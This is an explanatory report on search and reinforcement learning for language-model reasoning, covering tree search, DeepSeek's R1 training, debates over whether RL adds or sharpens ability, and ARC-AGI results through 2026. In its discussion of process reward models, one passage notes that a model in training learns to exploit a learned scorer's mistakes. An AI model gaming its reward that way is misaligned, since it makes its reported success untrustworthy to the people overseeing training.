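1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the program follows the move with the highest total of its average value so far and a bonus for having seldom been tried. A common form of the bonus is P√N / (1 + n), where P is the probability the language model gives the move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves at that point. Suppose move A has an average value of 0.6 after eight tries, with P = 0.5, and move B has 0.5 after one try, with P = 0.3.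 A totals 0.77 and B totals 0.95, so the program follows B.
2. **Expansion.** The language model writes several possible next lines after B, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. **Scoring.** The value model scores the new position. Suppose it gives 0.2.
4. **Backing up.** The program averages that score into every move on the path. B's average drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and its total falls to 0.67. A's is now 0.78, so the next round goes back to A.

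After a set number of rounds, the program chooses a first line, usually the one it has tried most, and starts the search again from there.

The method depends heavily on accurate scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends it only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate. Even at that accuracy, errors add up over a long solution. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time judges ten steps in a row correctly only about 35% of the time.

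### DeepSeek's failed attempts

AlphaZero became strong through a loop in which search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, training on those moves improved the network, and the improved network guided better searches. DeepSeek tried to build the same loop while developing R1.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team prompted its model to mark the steps of its reasoning so that a program could search over them. The team then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model it had already trained, to search for answers to a set of questions. It trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

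DeepSeek ran into two problems when it scaled this up. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than a chess position does, so the team capped how far the search could extend each point in the tree. The search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar solutions but not good overall. The team also found it inherently difficult to train the value model, which guides every step of the search, to judge partial reasoning finely enough. Without a value model that could do this, the language model did not keep improving from round to round.

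Process reward models also worked poorly for the team. Defining a single step in general reasoning is hard, and deciding whether a step is correct is harder. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling could not be scaled up. A language model in training also learns to exploit a learned scorer's mistakes, so the scorer needs retraining, which takes more resources. DeepSeek instead trained R1 with RL that rewarded little besides correct final answers.

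A capable laboratory knew how AlphaZero's search worked, tried it and dropped it for something simpler. This counts against the claim that search was easy, if "search" means the kind AlphaZero used. It also supports Chollet's June 2024 view that deliberate reasoning would be hard to add, at least for the design he preferred.

This evidence is limited, though, because DeepSeek gave no measurements for these attempts, and it said that its failures did not prove the methods unworkable. It also accepted that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, and that process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers. Other researchers have made a version of the loop work. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes ReST-MCTS, a 2024 system that trained its language model and its reward model on the results of its own tree searches. It needed no human labels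 and did better than picking the best of many samples. DeepSeek, working at the scale of a leading model, could not get such a loop to keep producing improvements.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who introduce a search method usually choose their own model and budget to test it, which makes the gains hard to compare. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods under the same conditions. The study used eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, generated more than 30 billion tokens, and tested on AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. It concluded that no single strategy was best everywhere.

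With plenty of compute, however, they recommended taking a majority vote over many samples for every type of model. On small budgets, the best method depended on the model. For some models it was best to start many attempts and accept the first to finish, because their shorter chains of thought were more often correct. R1 was right on 61% of its short attempts at hard problems and 48% of its long ones. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 22% and 45%, so stopping early would have discarded the longer attempts, which were more often correct.

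Beam search did badly. Wider beams used more compute but left accuracy flat or reduced it. Seven of the models have 2024 AIME results for both beam search with eight beams and voting over eight samples. Voting was more accurate for all seven, by between 7 and 50 percentage points, though the smallest margin is only two problems out of 30. This beam search kept the partial solutions to which the language model assigned the highest probability, without a process reward model to judge them. The result therefore shows that the probabilities a model assigns are a poor guide for search, but leaves open how well beam search would do with a good evaluator.

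Findings differ on whether a model's attempts should build on one another. DeepSeek attributed the weakness of voting partly to sampling each attempt independently, which prevents the model from learning from its other attempts. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from R1, did better on mathematics and programming with independent attempts than with attempts written one after another. This was mainly because a model that could see its earlier solutions explored fewer new ones. The two findings are compatible if a model gains most by learning from mistakes within each attempt and varying its approach between attempts.

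Tree search has done better in some tests. Wei and colleagues report that it routinely gains 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably. But they measure those gains against greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. Plain repeated sampling also beats that baseline, so the figure does not show how much the tree contributes.

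Ugadiarov and colleagues made the more useful comparison, using Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023. Their baseline, best-of-32, sampled 32 complete answers and used the value model to pick one. In Game24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, the baseline scored 54.1% with about 2,500 tokens, while an AlphaZero-style search averaged 84.3% with 2,000–4,000. The search's advantage was much smaller on school mathematics, where it scored 56.7% against the baseline's 53.4% and used about twice as many tokens.

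The same search did worse with more compute. At 16,000–18,000 tokens, its score on school mathematics fell to 53.6%, no better than best-of-32 with 3,500. The researchers found that it kept returning to a few moves and neglected better ones. They replaced AlphaZero's selection rule at the start of each search with sequential halving. With 8 candidate moves and 24 rounds of search, for example, the program gives each move one round and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four moves two rounds each, drops half again, and gives the last two four rounds each. With this and a change in how the program adds randomness, accuracy rose to 58.4% at the largest budget instead of falling. The model and its value estimates had therefore been good enough for further gains, but AlphaZero's rule for allocating compute had prevented them. The test used a weak model and did not include voting,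 so it provides little evidence about whether the repaired search would help a modern reasoning model.

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) questioned the usual practice of judging a partial solution by its average result. Suppose completions of one partial solution have scores averaging 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and completions of another average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The first is better for a single attempt, but if both follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 completions will score about 8.2 from the first and 10.5 from the second. The researchers' program samples a few completions from each partial solution, estimates the upper end of each distribution, and uses its remaining compute on the one with the highest predicted maximum. For the same total compute, it found higher-scoring answers than sampling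 whole answers did. The scores came from a reward model, however, so the gain carries over to correct answers only to the extent that correct answers receive higher scores.

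## Search learned by reinforcement learning inside the chain of thought

DeepSeek dropped tree search partly because it could not train a model to judge half-finished reasoning. For R1 it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no such model. The model being trained writes complete chains of thought, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that ended correctly more likely. If noticing mistakes and going back helps the model reach correct answers, those habits become more common too.

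### One training step

DeepSeek tried the method in its purest form on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that went from pretraining to RL without training on worked examples in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 chains of thought for each. The chains differed because the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. A program checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running it against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model could earn a further reward for using the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

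The training program then compares each chain with the others written for the same question. It calculates an advantage for chain i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four chains and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct chain gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct chain would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a correct chain counts for more when correct chains are rare. If all four chains are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

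The program then adjusts the weights so that tokens in chains with positive advantages become slightly more likely and tokens in chains with negative advantages slightly less likely. The full formula limits how much any chain can influence a single update. It also penalizes moving far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million chains.

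PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, needs a second network to predict how well an unfinished chain will end. DeepSeek pointed out that this prediction is especially hard for long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Comparing each finished chain's score with its group's average removes the need for that network.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) explains how a single reward for thousands of tokens can teach a model when to check its work. Training favours any feature that is more common in the correct chains than in the wrong ones for the same question. Suppose 4 of 16 chains are correct. A feature found in 3 of the 4 correct chains and 3 of the 12 wrong ones becomes more common, because 75% is more than 25%. A feature found in 2 correct chains and 9 wrong ones becomes rarer, because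 it appears in 50% of the correct chains and 75% of the wrong ones.

### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts, which commenters discuss under *o3*. The first showed performance rising with the compute used for RL, and the second with the compute used to think about each question. Both trends were roughly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis. The first chart mattered more for the cost of using such models, because extra RL improves a model's answers at the same inference budget. OpenAI did not publish its training method. It also left the compute axes unnumbered, so outsiders could not calculate how much compute either kind of gain required.

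In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. The training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

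The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not favor length. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. The count is weak evidence on its own, because longer responses contain more of almost every word. The model hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that different kinds of reflection develop at different stages. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the late increase in "wait".

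R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its chains of thought lengthened, the opposite of what LeCun's argument about accumulating errors would suggest. But the chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of readable examples before RL, which lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. Further training raised it to 79.8%.

In June 2024, Patel's optimistic friends had described almost exactly this method and expected it to work within a couple of years. OpenAI showed results three months later, and DeepSeek published a working recipe four months after that.

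### How little was needed

The RL run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the cost of training the base model.

Smaller models needed much less training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 140 steps. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.5% to 77.5%. By April 2025, several open projects, including SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, had released models trained this way, so other researchers could test the method without repeating the training.

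A model could also learn the habit without RL of its own. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate just 1,000 chains of thought written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. The training took less than half an hour on 16 GPUs and raised the model's 2024 AIME score from about 27% to 50%. The researchers could make the model reason for longer by appending the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which raised the score to 57%. Because s1 used distillation, it shows that a developer can copy long reasoning with little data and compute, but it doesn't show how much is needed to discover that reasoning in the first place.

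These results were cheap to produce partly because base models already had much of the ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled base models up to 2,048 times on the hardest AIME problems. Some correct answers contained long chains of thought in which the model reflected on its own work, though it had received no RL. DeepSeek explained its own success similarly, saying that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, and could therefore produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in V3-Base's training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other capable systems.

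In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen and Llama, the same RL on a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before RL, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama seldom did. After the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the answers in the examples were wrong. Apparently, RL could strengthen these habits only if the model already had them.

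Part of the gain from short RL runs comes from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, rather than from better reasoning. Benchmark software usually reads the final answer from a set place, and base models often put it somewhere else. Chen and colleagues drew this conclusion after they accepted a correct answer in any box the model produced, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

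So the claim that search was easy to add is fairly accurate for this method, provided the developer already has a strong base model. The RL algorithm is short and the reward is simple, but the base model is expensive and complex. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### Whether RL adds ability or sharpens it

If base models can already reason, RL may only make them do so more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the versions without that training caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems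 than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, the model solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

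Yue and colleagues found this pattern during training. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The researchers measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among the kinds it was most likely to write, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation from R1, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve even when it was given many attempts.

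Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's successful chains of thought for 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the theoretical version of this limit. Ordinary RL can reinforce only what the model samples, so it can never make an output likely if its starting probability is exactly zero. This strict limit hardly matters, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues noted that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. The dispute is about whether RL can make a model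 often produce solutions that the base model would not find in any practical number of attempts.

This is difficult because the advantage formula gives every chain an advantage of zero when all the chains for a question are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about standard RL, which has no successful reasoning to reinforce on the problems that most require new reasoning. A curriculum can help by starting with easier problems, so that the model can sometimes solve the harder ones by the time it reaches them.

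### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the best-known early reply to Yue and colleagues. It argued that much longer RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles that use letters to draw two-dimensional shapes. For a cleaner test, *RL Grokking Recipe* created families of artificial puzzles that required new strategies. After RL in several stages, its model solved every problem in one family.

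Abdulsalam and colleagues went further by checking what their model had learned. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented system for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". During pretraining, the model saw only single applications of a rule. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

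Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the 80 problems and none in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems of that kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts began to spread around training step 5,000 and overtook single-rule moves by about step 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

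The researchers also trained a model by imitation on its own successful attempts. It improved faster than with RL at first, then stalled. It often tried shortcuts, but many were invalid, because imitation copies every step of a successful attempt, including any mistakes. RL also learns from failures, so it made invalid shortcuts less common.

This is good evidence that RL can build new procedures out of old pieces, but the result depends on a token limit that the researchers chose. The base model already had all the rules and lacked only a way to apply them in fewer tokens. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when it simplified logic circuits. Some of the shortcuts it learned also worked on a type of circuit that it never had to simplify during training.

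Chen and colleagues questioned what Yue's measurements show. In their setup, the model attempts each problem eight times per training step. If it succeeds even once, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model repeat one approach and forget others. On two difficult benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems) raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

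After the same run, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of problems that the base model had solved, so the total concealed the gains. A problem that the base model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the base model could probably have solved some of the apparently new ones with more attempts.

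Their second experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. They scored wrong answers at −1 without comparing them to the group's average, so training could discourage failed approaches even when there was no successful one to copy. A refined version, which concentrates on problems the model seldom or never solves, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard group-relative training lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 16, 19 and 14 solved. On two other hard benchmarks, the refined version only matched the base model at 256 attempts, and it often lost some single-attempt accuracy.

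In November, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They began with a toy experiment in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common in its pretraining data than others. RL on the rare digits at first increased the number of images the network could classify correctly at least once in several attempts. With longer training, the network forgot the common digits and that number fell. It did not fall in this way for a network that began RL with random weights.

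They found related behaviour in language models. RL changed the models' internal representations so little that a linear approximation around the base model often predicted their outputs well. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while training on hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve. Gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget, but forgetting can cancel them out in mathematics, which the model has already practised heavily.

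This explanation fits most of the evidence, including ProRL's gains on letter puzzles and Yue's losses in mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL improves behaviour by changing the model's final output probabilities, while leaving its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This supports the sharpening view for arithmetic, in which a base model is presumably well practised.

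Nearly all of this evidence comes from relatively small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues' main experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used one training set. The leading laboratories train larger models for longer on a wider range of tasks, so the balance between sharpening and new ability may differ in their models.

Even pure sharpening would be valuable, because repeated sampling often produces a correct answer that neither a vote nor a scoring model can pick out, and RL can make that answer the model's usual one. In 2025 there was still much room for sharpening. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each left the model's single-attempt accuracy more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

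However, sharpening can make other forms of search less effective. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated sampling, reranking and verifier-guided search are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally. If RL removes those occasional successes, a verifier has no correct answers to select. The study covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A developer who plans to sample a model hundreds of times may therefore want to stop RL earlier than one who needs a good answer from a single sample.

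### Whether one chain is a search

A chain of thought from DeepSeek's training data shows a model proposing, checking and rejecting candidates on a small scale. The model has to find a positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square, m². It rewrites the condition as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289 and lists the two possible pairs of factors, 17 × 17 and 1 × 289. The first pair would make n zero, so the model rejects it. The second gives n = 12 and m = 145. The model then checks this answer by calculating 12⁴ + 289, which is 21,025, or 145².

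This is search by the definition, but it works differently from a program that keeps a tree. When AlphaZero returns to an earlier position, it starts again from exactly that position, whereas a language model that abandons an approach still has the failed attempt in its text. The failed attempt can help the model avoid repeating a mistake, but it can also lead the model to repeat it. No rule guarantees that the model will try every promising option.

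In return, the model can adjust how much it writes for each problem. R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on hard ones, and DeepSeek contrasted it with voting and tree search on this point. However, R1 sometimes reasons at length about easy questions.

Training also fits the definition of search, because the program samples 16 chains, checks them and uses the results to change what the model tries in future.

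R1 matched o1 on the AIME with single chains of thought, which showed that a model could reach o1's level without an explicit search tree. Many people in December 2024 assumed that o3 did need one. One commenter under *o3* wrote that the model "definitely" generated a tree, because a single chain could not use thousands of dollars' worth of compute without exceeding the amount of text a model can handle at once. Many separate chains can use just as much compute without any of them being long. The commenter later posted a correction, citing an unconfirmed rumour that o3 used a majority vote. ARC Prize's token counts fit a majority vote better than a tree.

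## The ARC-AGI results from 2024 to 2026

The debate about search began with ARC-AGI, which is also the best-documented benchmark in that debate because ARC Prize publishes costs and test conditions along with scores. Models reached high scores on all three versions, but the scores on each version support different conclusions about search, scale and ideas.

### One puzzle in three formats

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has two to six worked examples, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The solver has to find a rule that fits all the examples. Take an invented puzzle on a 3-by-3 grid. In the first example, a red square moves from the top left corner to the bottom left corner. The rule could be to flip the grid top to bottom, move every square down two rows, or let every square fall to the bottom. In the second example,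 a blue square moves from the centre to the bottom of the middle column. Flipping the grid would leave the blue square where it was, and moving it down two rows would push it off the grid, so only the third rule fits both examples.

The test grid has a red square in the top right corner and a green one directly below it. Neither example had two squares in one column, but if squares fall and cannot overlap, the green one lands on the floor and the red one rests on top of it. The solver has to produce the whole grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

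ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but uses harder rules, often several at once. For example, red squares might fall and blue ones rise, unless a green cell in the corner reverses both directions. People can still solve these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples and turns the puzzle into a game. The player sees a grid and has a few possible actions, but no instructions. For example, one action might make a square fall, and a level might end when the bottom row is full. The player has to discover rules like these by acting, then use them on harder levels.

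### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings that OpenAI had chosen, using 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but pass through the AI companies' servers during testing. o3 solved 75.7% of them with 6 samples per puzzle, and each puzzle took about 1.3 minutes and cost about $26. It solved 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which used 172 times the compute and took nearly 14 minutes per puzzle. The $26 figure is an estimate based on the price of o3-pro, a later product, at $80 per million tokens.

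The extra samples raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching 98% would have required roughly another hundredfold increase, or about $450,000 per puzzle. Better models eventually reached that level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in June 2026. Many later models have exactly the same score, so the test no longer separates the best ones. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out in July, the commentator Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described its cost per puzzle as negligible.

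Chollet had doubted in June 2024 that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and said that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would not impress him. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and gave no further details. There are only hundreds of those puzzles, and ARC Prize publishes them for training. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training to test, so outsiders could not tell how much the training had helped.

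The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize scored it at about 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. Those settings used far less compute than 1,024 samples, so the lower scores don't show that the December result was inflated. Chollet's forecast was wrong about what a laboratory could demonstrate, but the o3 that people could buy was still well short of 80% when his year ran out.

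o3 was not the only way to a high score, either. By December 2024, a large ensemble of cheap entries to the ARC contest could reach 81% on the private puzzles.

### Chollet's reading of o3, and the reply to it

Chollet explained the breakthrough with his earlier account of language models as stores of small programs. He wrote that handling a new task also requires combining those programs into one that fits it. The GPT models could not do this, but he argued that o3 could because it searched through possible chains of thought.

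He did not think o3 was quite the program search he had been recommending, because it had to rely on another model to evaluate its programs instead of running them. He also believed that o3 could not learn to write and evaluate programs by itself, as AlphaZero learns a board game, and that it depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled. DeepSeek's R1-Zero cast doubt on that belief a month later, because it learned to reason at length without any worked examples.

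One could object that Chollet had changed where he drew the line between language models and program search. In June, the question was whether a language model could reach 80%. In December, he classed a language model that writes long chains of thought as program search, so o3 counted as a success for his preferred method even though his forecast had failed. If o3 was simply the result of more of the RL used for o1, as OpenAI's Nat McAleese indicated, then the kind of system Chollet doubted in June had succeeded.

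Chollet's view has some merit. In October, before anyone outside OpenAI knew the result, he predicted that program search guided by deep learning would beat ARC. A model that proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and tries another is searching by any ordinary definition. But his definition of search became very broad. If every useful chain of thought is a program, and writing one is a search, almost any success by a reasoning model confirms his prediction. He also made a narrower guess, that an evaluator model guided the search as in AlphaZero. That was easier to test, and o3's token counts provide no evidence for it.

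### ARC-AGI-2 and the contest of 2025

Chollet also forecast that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. This time he overestimated AI. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, no AI system reached 5%. ARC Prize estimated from partial tests that the December version of o3 would score about 4% at its low-compute setting. The same system had solved three quarters of the older puzzles, so what it had learned carried over poorly to puzzles with harder rules in a familiar format.

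ARC Prize runs a yearly contest on the platform Kaggle, where entries run offline with limited compute. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Commercial models scored higher but cost more. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the semi-private set at $2.20 per puzzle.

NVARC and the 2024 winners both used test-time training, as Jack Cole had. A single puzzle with three examples offers very little to train on. To make three practice puzzles, the program can hide the solution to each example in turn and use the other two as the given examples. A square grid has eight orientations, counting rotations and mirror images, so three puzzles become 24, and swapping colours produces many more. The program turns all the grids in a puzzle the same way, so the rule stays consistent. If squares fell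 downwards before, they might now all move left. After training on these variants, the model attempts the real puzzle in several orientations. The program turns the answers back and keeps one that scores well in every orientation.

A refinement loop can revise a candidate solution instead of the weights. For the falling-squares puzzle, a language model might first write a program that moves every square down two rows. It passes the first example but fails the second, where the blue square leaves the grid. The loop returns this failure to the model, which writes a new program that moves each square down until it reaches the floor. The new program passes both examples, but on the test grid it might draw the red square over the green one, erasing the green one. The examples are a good verifier, but they cannot catch a mistake that appears only on other grids.

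ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop and described several versions. Jeremy Berman's system improves candidate rules written in ordinary English, while Eric Pang's improves Python programs and builds a library of useful pieces of code. SOAR also trains a language model on the records of its own searches, and it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using open models.

Loops also helped models that already wrote long chains of thought. The company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. The gain was roughly 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost, compared with about 5 for o3's extra samples on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ, but it is consistent with the idea that attempts that use feedback raise scores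 more than independent ones. According to ARC Prize, such loops work only where the model already knows enough about the subject.

Longer reasoning does not always mean that a puzzle is harder. On one puzzle that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

ARC Prize had also begun to doubt its own benchmarks. In one test, Deep Think received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training. The hidden puzzles were new to the model, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for this familiarity to help. ARC Prize could not tell how much it helped, or whether any developer had trained on ARC data on purpose. The rise in scores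 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 therefore reflects both better reasoning and greater familiarity with ARC puzzles, and keeping the test puzzles secret does not show how much each contributed.

### The offline winner of 2026

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize said that for puzzles in this format, engineering was now the main limit on accuracy, while science and ideas still limited efficiency. It expected to keep running the contest until somebody reached 85% within the compute limit. However, ARC Prize later announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the final year and that the top score would win the grand prize whether or not it reached 85%.

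Four teams passed 85% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen worked with Fields Model, a non-profit Austrian initiative, and developed the system with support from its founder, Simon Frieder. According to the initiative's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system ran without internet access, used open-source AI and beat 3,542 other teams.

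A rise from 24% to 91% in one year, under a limit on compute, is some of the best evidence in the ARC record that methods matter, because more computation at test time cannot explain much of it. However, contestants can start from open models that others have trained, and those models improved greatly in the same year, partly because their developers used more compute to train them. A fair test of ideas alone would be to run Chen's method on the open models of 2025.

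The result also partly supports Mike Knoop's October 2024 forecast that an outsider would beat ARC. Chen's system is the sort of entry he had in mind, but commercial models beat ARC first. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by June 2026, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July.

### Small models trained from scratch

Other researchers asked how little computation the puzzles needed. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award for the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

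CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, without branching search, to find the shortest description that reproduces the examples. The idea is that a rule such as "squares fall" is shorter than a list of where every square went, and more likely to be right about a new grid. CompressARC solved at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

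In September 2026, researchers at the technology company Cognizant reported a much higher score from a model with 75 million parameters. They had set out to train an evaluator for a search over grids. That did not work well, but the model they built to generate candidates did well by itself. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when allowed two answers per puzzle. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took just over four hours on a single GPU. o3 had scored 82.8% on the same set with six samples, after pretraining on a large share of the internet.

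These systems show that solving ARC-AGI-1 does not require a large model. But their designers built in much of what a large model has to learn. Cognizant's model, for example, keeps track of each cell's row and column and trains on rotated and recoloured copies of ARC puzzles. In terms of Chollet's formula, the designers supplied the prior knowledge, so a high score is weaker evidence of the system's own ability to learn. The approach also transferred badly to ARC-AGI-2, where it scored about 17%, or 22% with eight models combined.

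*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch later reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above NVARC's 2025 score but far below Chen's.

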